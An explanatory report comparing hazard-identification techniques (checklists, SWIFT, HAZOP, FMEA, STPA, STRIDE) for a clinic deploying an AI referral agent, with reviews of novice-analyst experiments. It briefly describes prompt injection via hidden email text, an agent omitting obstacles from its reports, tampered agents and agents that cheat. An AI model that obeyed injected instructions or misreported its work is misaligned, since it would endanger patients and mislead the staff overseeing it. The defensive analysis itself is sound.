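Staff who use an AI system also get clearer feedback on some errors than on others. The first person to read a rude draft will notice the problem, but if a summary omits a referral letter, nobody may ever connect the omission with what happens to the patient. A change of model can also make what staff have learned unreliable, because the new version may mishandle a type of request that the old one handled well.

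Training can give people feedback that ordinary work does not. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 papers and found that training improved drivers' hazard perception by 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect. Results were more consistent when the training made people take an active part. It is less clear whether the improvement lasts or carries over to real driving. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that the tests often closely resemble the training, so higher scores may partly reflect familiarity. They describe a randomised trial in which six weekly sessions reduced hard braking and speeding, but also a Californian study in which a 40-minute course raised test scores without reducing crashes overall.

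### How far the results carry over to AI

Some AI hazards are like asbestos, which is harder to see than an unprotected edge. The receptionist may see no sign of a hidden instruction in an email or a change of model. Other hazards, such as the overlooked chest pain, are like the paracetamol case, because someone must combine a fact about the clinic with a fact about the system to recognise them. Clinic staff would probably identify only a small share of either kind.

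The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to deployers of AI systems. The participants did visual tasks in which the hazard, or some sign of it, was already in the scene. Before launch, a practice manager may have only a product description and a demonstration, and must imagine behaviour that has not happened yet, which is probably harder. The manager also has far less experience of AI agents than the construction workers had of building sites. But the manager can take a week over the task, question the supplier and ask colleagues, none of which the participants could do.

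A more basic difference is that researchers in construction could reasonably treat safety professionals as experts on building sites, whereas it is doubtful that AI specialists are experts on how a clinic works. Expertise tends to be narrow. In *How novice and expert anaesthetists understand expertise in anaesthesia*, experienced anaesthetists said that a colleague could be an expert only in a particular subspecialty, and that expertise fades without use. Even people whose work looks similar attend to different things. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021) reports that commercial pilots spend more time looking at their instruments than military pilots, who spend more time looking out of the window.

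An AI specialist also rarely learns what happens after the clinic acts on a draft, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition is not met for that part of the problem. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) concluded that the same person does not always have both narrow technical expertise and an understanding of the context, and that this should influence who joins a team.

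General technical experience may not help much either. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had secretly tampered with. Very few noticed, and IT professionals did no better than anyone else. They tended to judge the quality of the agent's output without questioning what had led the agent to produce it. However, the participants were trying to finish a task and had not been told to look for hazards, and IT professionals are not necessarily machine learning specialists.

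Ordinary users notice some harms that specialists leave out. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) classifies the harms that people describe in Reddit posts. It separates four kinds of privacy harm where the repository compiled by Slattery and colleagues has a single category. It also includes grief at the loss of a discontinued AI companion, which appears in none of the expert classifications the paper reviews. The users seldom linked large-scale harms, such as the concentration of power, to a particular product. Their posts are mostly about things they had already experienced or feared, so they are weak evidence of what people would foresee before using a system. But they do show that a reference list written only by AI specialists could omit real hazards.

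## How structured hazard-identification techniques work

People who search for hazards unaided tend to find the ones most obvious to them. A structured technique gives them a fixed set of questions to ask about each part of the system. A novice can follow the questions but still has to supply the answers, so a technique's value to a non-specialist depends largely on how much its questions hint at the answers.

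### The clinic's agent

Suppose a community clinic receives referrals by email from family doctors, opticians and a nearby hospital. It has bought an AI agent that can read the shared inbox, search patients' records, change the appointment diary and send texts. The practice manager draws the process in seven steps:

1. **Arrive.** A referrer emails a letter to the inbox, usually as an attachment.
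2. **Read.** The agent picks out the patient's name, date of birth and medical problem.
3. **Match.** The agent finds the patient's record.
4. **Sort.** The agent decides whether the referral is urgent and which clinician should see the patient.
5. **Book.** The agent puts an appointment in the diary, and may move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent one.
6. **Text.** The agent texts the patient the date, time and place, and sends reminders until the patient confirms.
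7. **Check.** At the end of the day the agent lists its bookings and any referrals it could not handle, and a receptionist reads the list.

### Checklists

A checklist is a set of hazards or questions that somebody else has written. The manager considers whether each item could apply to the clinic.

A checklist compiled from AI incidents and tests might include invented facts, manipulation by outsiders and obstacles that an agent fails to report. The first item could help the manager see that the agent might invent a missing date of birth at step 2. The second applies to step 1, where a stranger's email could contain instructions in white text on a white background, which the receptionist cannot see but the agent might follow. The third applies to step 7, where the daily list might omit a letter that the agent could not open. A manager who had never heard of hidden instructions could still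 find that hazard, because the checklist provides the technical knowledge.

The person who writes a general checklist has never seen this clinic, so the checklist is unlikely to mention that a family of four shares one mobile phone and that a text about a teenager's appointment could reach a parent. Checklists also depend on past experience, and there is little of it with AI agents.

### SWIFT

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a guided brainstorm that the chemical industry developed as a quicker alternative to HAZOP. *SWIFT*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS), recommends a team of four to eight, including a leader and a record-keeper. The leader announces a category, such as operating errors, and the team suggests questions beginning "What if" or "How could". The team writes down as many questions as possible before answering any, because discussion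 interrupts the flow of ideas. When the ideas run out, the leader turns to a checklist for that category. The team then works through the questions and fills in a log.

| Category | What if ... | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating errors | the receptionist is on leave and nobody reads the daily list? | Referrals that the agent could not handle wait unseen | None | Appoint a deputy |
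| External influences | the hospital starts sending links instead of attachments? | The agent sorts referrals using only the covering note | The receptionist might notice | Ask the hospital to warn the clinic of changes |
| Utility failures | the text service stops working after step 5? | Patients miss appointments they never heard about | Later reminders | Telephone patients whose texts did not arrive |

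The receptionist could have suggested all three. ASEMS advises teams to brainstorm before they consult the checklist, so that it does not become a "cheat sheet" that stifles creativity. That makes sense for experienced engineers, but a clinic's staff may run out of ideas about AI after a few minutes and would then have to rely on the checklist for most of the technical hazards.

ASEMS also warns that SWIFT relies only on what the participants know, and that a reviewer will struggle to spot omissions because there is no formal structure to check the log against. Nobody at the clinic will ask "What if the supplier replaces the model overnight?" unless they know that suppliers do this. The equipment-malfunction category is little help, because every part of the system may appear to work normally after an unannounced update.

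### HAZOP

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, the company had concluded that the quality of its safety reviews depended too heavily on who took part. The technique spread through the chemical industry after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

A HAZOP team takes one part of a system at a time and states its design intent, meaning what that part should do. The team then combines that intent with guidewords such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to produce possible deviations. For a pipe that carries fuel between two ships, "no" gives "no flow". The team looks for causes of each deviation, such as a closed valve, then for consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes if the safeguards seem too weak.

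The clinic has a procedure instead of a pipe. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe a version called procedure HAZOP for reviewing sequences of operations. A guideword table from the University of Idaho includes deviations in time and order, such as "too late", "step skipped" and "extra actions". On the clinic's drawing, the guidewords might produce these hazards:

- **"Part of" at step 2.** The agent reads the covering email but not the attached letter, which describes the urgent symptom.
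- **"Late" at step 5.** The agent books a patient with suspected cancer for a date after a specialist should have seen them.
- **"As well as" at step 6.** The text gives the reason for the appointment as well as the time, and someone else reads it.

Applying "other than" to step 2 produces the deviation "the agent does something other than read the email". A security specialist would probably think of hidden instructions, but the receptionist might write "misreads the letter" and go on to the next guideword.

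Rushton, Gowers and colleagues recognise this weakness in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They surveyed ten offshore operators and note that teams struggle to do justice to the broadest guidewords. Even when a guideword produces the right deviation, the team may not recognise what could cause it. The same hazard often comes up under several guidewords, which gives the team a second chance to find it but also makes the work tedious. Applying seven guidewords to each of seven steps would give the clinic 49 combinations to discuss.

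Rushton and colleagues also found that companies differed in how they treated start-up, shutdown and other unusual operations, which are often more dangerous than normal running. The clinic should therefore analyse a day when the agent is out of service, staff book appointments by hand, and the agent later resumes work with a diary containing bookings it did not make.

### FMEA and the risk priority number

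In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the ways each step could fail, along with the causes and effects of each failure. At step 3, for example, the agent might match a letter to another patient with the same name. At step 6, it might text a number the patient no longer uses.

The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, with a high detectability score for a failure that people are unlikely to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which the team uses to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why this calculation is invalid, using a pair of scores that fits two of the clinic's failures:

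| Failure | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk priority number | Number if severity rises by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text does not mention which entrance to use | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| The agent treats an urgent referral as routine | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

The two failures tie, although the missing entrance might make a patient a few minutes late and the failure involving the urgent referral might let a cancer grow. If the team decides to raise both severity scores by one point, the missing entrance gains 64 points and the urgent referral gains only 24, because each extra point of severity adds the product of the other two scores (8 × 8 for the first failure and 3 × 8 for the second).

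The error is multiplying ratings from ordinal scales, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. The team could therefore assign any ten increasing numbers to the same ten descriptions of severity without changing its judgment of either failure, but its choice could change which failure ranks higher. If it replaced 3 with 2 and 8 with 9, the urgent referral would score 216 and the missing entrance 128. If it replaced 3 with 5 and 8 with 9, the missing entrance would score 320 and the urgent referral 216.

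The scores also look more precise than they are. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an earlier engineering critique, point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible scores, and the two highest are 1,000 and 900. A score of 72 can come from 24 different combinations of ratings, which may describe very different risks. They found FMEA useful for helping a team map and understand a process, but they advise hospitals not to rely on it alone to set priorities. A clinic could keep the list of failures, skip the multiplication and deal with the most severe failures first.

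With a new AI agent, the probability score is close to a guess. Errors in the detectability score can be harder to notice. Suppose the team gives "the agent cannot open the letter" a 2, meaning easy to detect, because the daily list will show the problem. If the agent leaves such obstacles out of its reports, the right score might be 9. FMEA doesn't prompt the team to question the list, because the team usually considers one failure at a time.

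### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask who or what controls each action and when that action would be dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The clinic first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as harm to a patient from delayed treatment (L1) and disclosure of private information (L2). It then lists hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "a patient with an urgent problem has no timely appointment" (H1, leading to L1) and "someone else can read details of a patient's care" (H2, leading to L2). This is narrower than the usual meaning of "hazard", so "the agent misreads a letter" counts as a cause, which the team deals with later. The handbook suggests listing no more than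 about seven to ten hazards, so the number in an STPA is not comparable with the number in a SWIFT log.

The team rearranges the clinic's drawing into a control structure, which shows who controls what. The manager controls the agent through instructions and permissions, the agent controls the diary and the texts, and the receptionist can correct either. Feedback travels the other way, through diary entries, delivery receipts and the daily list. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. For example, the receptionist might believe that every failed referral appears on the list. The supplier belongs in the structure too, because it can change the AI model, but a manager who does not know this may leave the supplier out.

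**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each action in turn and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Not providing the action | The agent books no appointment when an urgent letter arrives as a scanned image (H1) |
| Providing the action | The agent moves a patient's appointment to make room for another when the first patient's problem is also urgent (H1) |
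| Providing it too early, too late or out of order | The agent texts an urgent patient before the diary has accepted the booking, and the diary then rejects it (H1) |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The agent stops sending reminders before a patient with an urgent problem has confirmed (H1) |

The last type applies only to actions that continue for some time, such as a series of reminders. Every entry must include the context that makes the action unsafe, because an action such as moving an appointment is usually harmless. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the dangerous contexts.

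STPA is a worst-case method, so an entry stays in the table even if the receptionist would probably catch the mistake. The team therefore avoids FMEA's problem with detectability scores.

The team now develops **loss scenarios**, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe action might not have its intended effect. The handbook lists causes such as breakdowns, faulty decision rules, unsafe commands from another controller, and a false picture of the situation because information is missing, late or misread. For example, the agent might move an urgent patient's appointment because the diary does not show why that patient is coming, or send a correct text to an old number.

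The handbook also prompts analysts to consider rules that become inadequate as things change, and faults that an adversary might introduce. These prompts point towards silent model updates and hidden instructions more directly than HAZOP's guidewords do. Other technical hazards would still be easy to miss. The prompt about decision rules might lead the team to re-examine a harmless-looking instruction like the one that made Vaid's agents cheat more often, but they would probably see nothing wrong with it.

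STPA also takes time to learn. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) advises that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there.

### STPA on machine-learning products and agents

Researchers have applied STPA to ordinary AI products as well as to aircraft and cars. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in it (including local businesses) and 145 possible losses. With a language model's help, they listed 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50.

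Some of the results would have been easy to miss. One hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues also treated changing the language model as a control action, so they could ask what would happen if developers changed it too early or too late. In one scenario, developers trusted a new version's improvements without checking how it worked with the rest of the product. The analysis also showed that the researchers' own monitoring plan did nothing to ensure that anyone regularly looked at the dashboard.

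The length of the list is poor evidence of its quality. Hong and colleagues did not compare it with a reference list, and some entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features more than dangers. Hong and colleagues also say that developers rarely use STPA because it takes a lot of time and most developers lack training in safety engineering. Software researchers did this analysis, so it does not show how well a clinic could do one.

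*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example much closer to the clinic's. An agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. Each tool works correctly, but using them together causes harm. The clinic's agent could cause the same kind of harm at steps 5 and 6 by moving one patient's appointment and explaining that another patient needs an urgent cancer test.

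Doshi and colleagues began with what the people involved value. The user values privacy, so disclosure of private information is a loss, and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so a delay is another. The researchers used these losses to write two requirements. Emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected by a change. A practice manager could plausibly identify these losses and write these requirements.

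The next stage needs a programmer. Doshi and colleagues turned the requirements into exact rules about which data may enter an email and which action must follow another. They then used software to search a simplified model of the agent for violations. The search found leaks of private data when the rules were absent and no violations when they were in force. They had not yet built a system to enforce the rules on a working agent. They also restrict their approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. A clinic can likewise make its own analysis easier by removing any tool that the seven steps do not require.

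### STRIDE

STRIDE is a technique for finding ways to attack a system. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores and how information moves between them. The analyst then considers six classes of threat to the diagram's elements. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

| Class | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
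| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger sends a referral in a real doctor's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Someone alters a letter's urgency before the agent reads it |
| Repudiation | Not admitting responsibility for an action | A member of staff cancels an appointment and blames the agent, and the records cannot settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | A former partner who kept a patient's old phone receives the texts |
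| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Hundreds of false referrals fill the diary |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Instructions in an email make the agent open other patients' records |

Microsoft used to ask people to brainstorm threats and found that they did much better with this structure. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes the list of potential threats as following automatically from the diagram. The classes of threat do follow automatically, but examples of each class are harder to produce. The clinic's manager might take "elevation of privilege" to mean a stolen administrator's password. Only someone who knows that text in an email can direct the agent will see that anyone who can email the clinic might be able to use the agent's permissions.

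STRIDE also gives little help with accidents. Nobody attacks the clinic when the agent overlooks a symptom in a badly scanned letter.

### Are the older techniques out of date?

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) rest on the outdated assumption that accidents begin when a component fails or an operating condition drifts. Software rarely fails in that sense. It causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous, or by interacting badly with other parts that also work as designed.

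The clinic could have an accident of this kind if the manager told the agent to book referrals in the order they arrive. The agent would follow the instruction exactly, and a patient with suspected cancer would wait behind 40 people with sore knees. A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent, and here there are none. An STPA team would ask when booking the next patient is unsafe, which leads fairly directly to the flaw in the instruction.

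Leveson's main evidence for STPA is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a shortcoming in the plant's automatic controls that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem in less than half the time, with less than half as many people. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson developed STPA. She describes HAZOP as very powerful and acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons.

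She also discusses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The original tests had shown that a catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid used to warm the reactors. The composition of the catalyst later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. During a restart the two substances reacted, the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and a reactor exploded. A clinic relies on outdated tests in the same way if it tests its agent in January and never learns that the supplier changed the model in June.

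Moerdijk also suggests a limit to what any technique can do. The designers and operators all believed the reaction was impossible. A prompt about changes over time might have led someone to ask about the catalyst, but the team would still have had to find out that its composition had changed and that this mattered.

Other researchers worry more about whether people will finish the analysis. In *Prospective Hazard Analysis*, Ward, Clarkson and colleagues (2010) developed a set of methods for Britain's National Health Service. They concluded that techniques from high-hazard industries may be excessive for many healthcare problems, and that methods must be practical enough not to deter staff but rigorous enough to be worth doing. They proposed a short preliminary review for less skilled users, followed by a fuller assessment if the review showed it was needed.

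Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, suggest using SWIFT similarly, as a first stage before more detailed techniques. The limited evidence they found suggests that healthcare workers consider it credible and easy to learn. In *A new way to figure out what went wrong*, Card argues that there is no evidence that the extra time FMEA takes improves results. This lack of evidence is a reason to doubt FMEA's reputation, but it does not show that SWIFT finds as many hazards.

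Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, prefer qualitative methods for a different reason. A full calculation of risk multiplies the frequency of each possible event, f, by its consequence, c, and adds up the results: R = Σ fᵢcᵢ. For a system built on a language model, nobody can list all the events or reliably estimate their frequencies. They therefore recommend methods such as checklists, HAZOP and a variant of FMEA, which smaller projects can use without advanced mathematics.

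A clinic has reason to consider both what a competent team can find, which is Leveson's concern, and what ordinary staff will complete, which is the concern of Ward and colleagues. A half-finished STPA may be less useful than a finished SWIFT, but a finished SWIFT could easily miss an unsafe instruction that the agent follows correctly. A reasonable compromise is to use SWIFT on all seven steps and then apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to booking, moving appointments and texting, which affect patients directly. Staff could use the four types without learning the rest of STPA, though they would not have its prompts about causes.

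### What each technique supplies and presupposes

The techniques need different amounts of information, and ASEMS recommends choosing between SWIFT and HAZOP partly on that basis. They also take different amounts of time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which presents a tool for automating STPA, describes the technique as rigorous but labour-intensive. The times in the table are rough estimates for a process as small as the clinic's and exclude training.

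| Technique | Input needed | Time | Who can run it | Knowledge it supplies | Knowledge it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A relevant list and a description of the system | An hour or two | One member of staff | Specific hazards that the author knew about, including technical ones | Local circumstances, and enough understanding to apply each item |
| SWIFT | An outline of the process and a checklist | Half a day | A small team whose leader has some training | Categories of question | Almost everything specific about the work and the AI |
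| HAZOP | A detailed description of every step and its purpose | One to three days | A mixed team with a skilled leader | A systematic set of deviations | What could cause each deviation, and whether the intended behaviour is safe |
| FMEA | A flowchart of the process | One to three days | A mixed team with a leader | A format for recording failures at each step | How each step fails, how often, and whether anyone would notice |
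| STPA | An account of who controls what and what feedback they receive | Several days | A trained analyst working with clinic staff | Four types of unsafe action and a list of general causes, including change and attack | Which contexts are dangerous, and how the agent reaches its decisions |
| STRIDE | A data-flow diagram | Half a day to a day | Someone who understands software | Six classes of attack | How an attacker could carry out each class of attack on an AI agent |

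## Experiments with first-time users of the techniques

Several researchers have tested whether beginners can answer the questions in a structured technique. They taught students a technique for a few hours, gave them a system to analyse and scored the results against a reference list. None of the systems was an AI agent. Most of the students either predicted the mistakes people would make when using a machine or looked for ways to attack a piece of software.

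### Mistakes at a vending machine

In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber asked 72 students to predict what could go wrong when someone uses a 50p coin to buy a 24p chocolate bar from a machine. All had used the machine before, and all attended a lecture and watched a video on human error. Half then made their predictions without further help, while the other half had an extra hour of training in Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), which Stanton and Baber developed.

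An analyst using TAFEI lists the steps the buyer should take and draws the states the machine can be in, such as waiting for a coin. The analyst then fills in a grid with a cell for every move from one state to another. Some moves are impossible and some lead towards the chocolate. The rest, which the machine allows but the buyer does not want, are the predicted errors.

The researchers compiled the reference list by secretly watching 75 purchases and noting the types of error that buyers made. A false alarm is a predicted error that none of those buyers made.

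| Group (36 students each) | Errors predicted (of 9) | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training only | 2.8 (31%) | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| TAFEI, first attempt | 4.3 (48%) | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| TAFEI, second attempt | 5.4 (60%) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| TAFEI, third attempt | 5.4 (60%) | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Stanton and Baber give the first two scores as 25% and 39% because they divide by 11 error types. But the hits and misses in both groups add up to nine, and the paper's appendix marks nine types as observed. Stanton and Baber also count nine in *Error by design*. The higher percentages, from dividing by nine, are therefore probably right, although the gain from TAFEI is 1.5 errors either way.

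The gain came without more false alarms, but its cause is unclear. The researchers gave the TAFEI group a finished list of steps and a finished diagram of the machine's states, and the other group had neither. The grid may have helped, or having the steps written down may have been enough. If the steps were enough, a clinic could get much of the benefit by drawing its process before asking what might go wrong.

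Some errors were much easier to predict than others. On the first attempt, 29 of the 36 TAFEI students predicted that a buyer would forget to take the change, but only one predicted that a buyer would push the flap too early. The grid should expose moves made in the wrong order, such as this one, so having the right technique did not ensure that students used it fully.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable predictions. Thirteen students thought a buyer might forget to pick up the chocolate, which counted against them because nobody forgot it in the 75 purchases. An analyst who predicted a rare but serious failure of an AI agent would be marked down in the same way if it did not occur during the study.

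The TAFEI group repeated the exercise twice, a week apart, and could see the observed errors after each attempt. Their recall rose to 60% and then levelled off. Some of the improvement may be memory, because the machine was the same each time. Surprisingly, the students still missed 3.6 of the nine errors on average, even after they could look at the answers.

### Why some techniques produce many false alarms

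In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber compare TAFEI with the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) by testing both on the same vending machine. With SHERPA, the analyst classifies each step as an action, a check, a selection, a message to someone or a search for information. Each class has a list of possible errors, up to ten for an action, and the analyst keeps the credible ones.

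SHERPA novices predicted more of the real errors than TAFEI novices but also raised far more false alarms. In an earlier experiment that Stanton and Baber cite, SHERPA users averaged 15.4 false alarms, compared with 1.5 for first-time TAFEI users. Even if every SHERPA user had predicted all nine real errors, only 37% of the group's predictions would have been correct (9 out of 24.4).

Novices using SHERPA keep too many implausible errors, partly because the method produces so many suggestions. Ten suggestions for each of seven steps make 70 possible errors, most of which will never happen. SHERPA is meant to be used with a subject expert who can help reject the implausible ones. Novices prefer to be safe, so they keep anything they cannot rule out. TAFEI gives them less to reject because it includes only moves that the machine permits.

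HAZOP's guidewords also generate many possibilities for each step, so they probably carry the same risk. A practice manager can easily reject "the patient receives the text before the clinic receives the letter", but to reject "the agent invents a referral that nobody sent", the manager would have to know whether agents do that. A non-specialist could therefore produce a long list that includes many of the real hazards and be unable to tell which ones are real. Someone with technical knowledge might need only an hour or two to shorten the list.

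Stanton and Baber combine misses and false alarms into a sensitivity index, which averages the share of real errors that the analyst predicted and the share of non-errors that the analyst correctly left out. On the first TAFEI attempt, these shares were 4.3 out of 9 and 67.5 out of 69, giving an index of 0.73. This is less impressive than it looks, because an analyst who predicted no errors would score 0.5. The two techniques have similar sensitivity, but a clinic might still prefer SHERPA's longer list, since wasting a few minutes on a false alarm is better than missing an overdose that could kill someone.

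Results were poorer on another device. In *What price ergonomics?*, Stanton and Young trained eight people in a range of methods and compared their predictions with how 30 people used a radio-cassette machine. They measured the match as a correlation, where 0 means the predictions were unrelated to what users did. SHERPA scored 0.24, checklists 0.21 and heuristics (general rules of good design) 0.09. Eight analysts are too few for precise figures, but the scores are low for a household device. Stanton and Baber themselves doubt that a novice could successfully analyse a complex system, because that takes knowledge of the field as well as skill in the technique.

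### Attacks on an online newspaper

The best evidence on beginners with a more complicated system comes from a study of STRIDE. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing a digital newspaper. The teams had three lectures and a four-hour laboratory session, then about ten days to finish at home. Each team could analyse only part of the system if it wished.

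They also had STRIDE's catalogue of threats, a set of branching checklists. Two of the researchers decided which entries in the catalogue applied to the newspaper system and scored the teams' reports against those entries.

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The typical team's recall was lower, because two teams raised the average. One found 53 of 55 threats and another found 38 of 60. The other eight found between 13% (eight of 60) and 37%. Teams that spent longer did not find more valid threats, although ten teams are too few to rule out a modest effect.

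The students' recall was low even though the catalogue they were using contained every threat on the reference list. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that the number of entries overwhelmed them. The checklists for denial of service have up to 20 entries, and the teams missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found. The teams also seem to have had trouble understanding repudiation (denying responsibility for an action), since they reported about as many invalid threats as valid ones in that category. A practice manager using a long checklist of AI hazards could likewise be overwhelmed or misunderstand the entries, even if the checklist contains every hazard that matters.

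The work was also slow. The teams found 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, or 0.9 when the time spent writing up their findings is included. They saved time by describing one example of each type of threat. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one person examining every part of the diagram at the students' pace would need seven working days for the smallest version and 26 for the largest.

In the third year, 16 new students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, so the earlier result was not limited to an unprotected system. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and they found only 0.5 valid threats an hour.

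These four teams also provide some evidence that STRIDE helped. In the security requirements they wrote before using it, all four assumed that the system would check users' identities, although the assignment asked them to address that problem. Afterwards they proposed strong passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for repeated login attempts. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the system.

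### Do beginners know what they have missed?

The students typically rated the STRIDE tasks of drawing the diagram and matching its parts to the classes of threat as easy, and finding and documenting the threats as of normal difficulty. From these ratings and conversations at the final exams, Scandariato and colleagues concluded that the students did not realise how many threats they had overlooked.

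That is indirect evidence of overconfidence, because nobody asked the students to estimate their own recall. People can find a procedure easy to follow and still suspect that their list is incomplete. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned a more direct test, in which participants would rate their own precision and recall.

Teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder tended to find more valid threats, with a strong correlation of 0.81. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that people do better when they appreciate how hard the task is. It is equally possible that searching more thoroughly made the work seem harder. Either way, if a practice manager finds STRIDE easy, that is not a sign that their list of threats is nearly complete.

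### Later experiments with STRIDE

Precision has been much lower in later experiments. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated a 2018 experiment in which 110 students analysed a remote home-monitoring system. Both experiments compared going through the diagram one element at a time with going through it one interaction at a time, such as a sensor sending a reading to the system. Neither found a significant difference in precision.

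| System and year of study | Students | Time per team | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, first two years | 41, in teams of 3 to 5 | 25 person-hours | 0.81 |
| Newspaper, third year | 16, in teams of 4 | 74 person-hours | 0.76 |
| Home monitoring, 2018 | 110, in teams of up to 5 | About 3.5 to 4 hours | 0.62 by element, 0.58 by interaction |
| Home monitoring, 2022 | 45, nearly all in pairs | About 2 hours | 0.40 by element, 0.43 by interaction |

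The pairs in 2022 found between five and six valid threats on average, and two of the 22 teams found none. Strict marking may partly explain these results, so they are limited evidence that small teams in a hurry, such as clinic staff who set aside an afternoon, produce mostly invalid threats. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as invalid if the students left out its description or an assumption it relied on, even when they had matched the right class of threat to the right part of the system. One team had 63 entries marked invalid. Mbaka and Tuma also graded the students only on taking part, whereas the newspaper project counted towards its students' marks.

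Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so the figures of 0.36 and 0.31 from the newspaper system remain the main evidence on how much beginners miss when they use STRIDE. The experiments agree more on which kinds of threat beginners find. In all of them, students reported fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of most other classes. Tuma and Mbaka note that experts cover the six classes more evenly. The gap matters for the clinic because elevation of privilege includes hidden instructions in an email to its agent.

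### STPA compared with FMEA

The Stuttgart experiment, reported in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), tested beginners, unlike Leveson's comparison of STPA with HAZOP at a fertiliser plant, which involved practised analysts.

In one experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, FMEA and fault trees to identify safety requirements for software. They did best with STPA, then FMEA, and worst with fault trees, but STPA took them the longest. The study suggests that STPA's advantage extends beyond experts, though the ranking is tentative because there were only 21 students, and the study did not include HAZOP. Whether a clinic would benefit from STPA depends on whether it has time to finish the analysis.

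### Pooling analysts and methods

Combining several people's lists might catch hazards that one beginner misses. *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) compared four techniques for predicting the mistakes that a flight deck's design causes during approach and landing. Pooling the predictions of several analysts using several techniques gave higher sensitivity than three of the techniques used alone, but not higher than the fourth, the Human Error Template, which is designed specifically for pilots' errors. Prompts written for a particular kind of system may therefore help as much as extra analysts and methods.

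Pooling also helps less when people tend to miss the same problem. Only one of the 36 vending-machine students predicted the flap error on the first attempt, so a random group of five would have included that student about one time in seven. Similarly, five receptionists could pool their lists and still miss hidden instructions.

### Differences between the students and a clinic's staff

The task in these experiments was easier than it would be in a clinic. The students in the vending-machine experiment received finished diagrams. The STRIDE teams drew their own, but they worked from about 50 pages of documentation, including diagrams of the software, and all their drawings were correct. A practice manager may have only a sales brochure to work from, and could leave an important part of the system out of the diagram.

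The STRIDE students had also studied software design and network security, and Scandariato and colleagues report that the students had more training in STRIDE than is standard at Microsoft. Someone without that background would probably find fewer technical hazards and misunderstand more of the catalogue.

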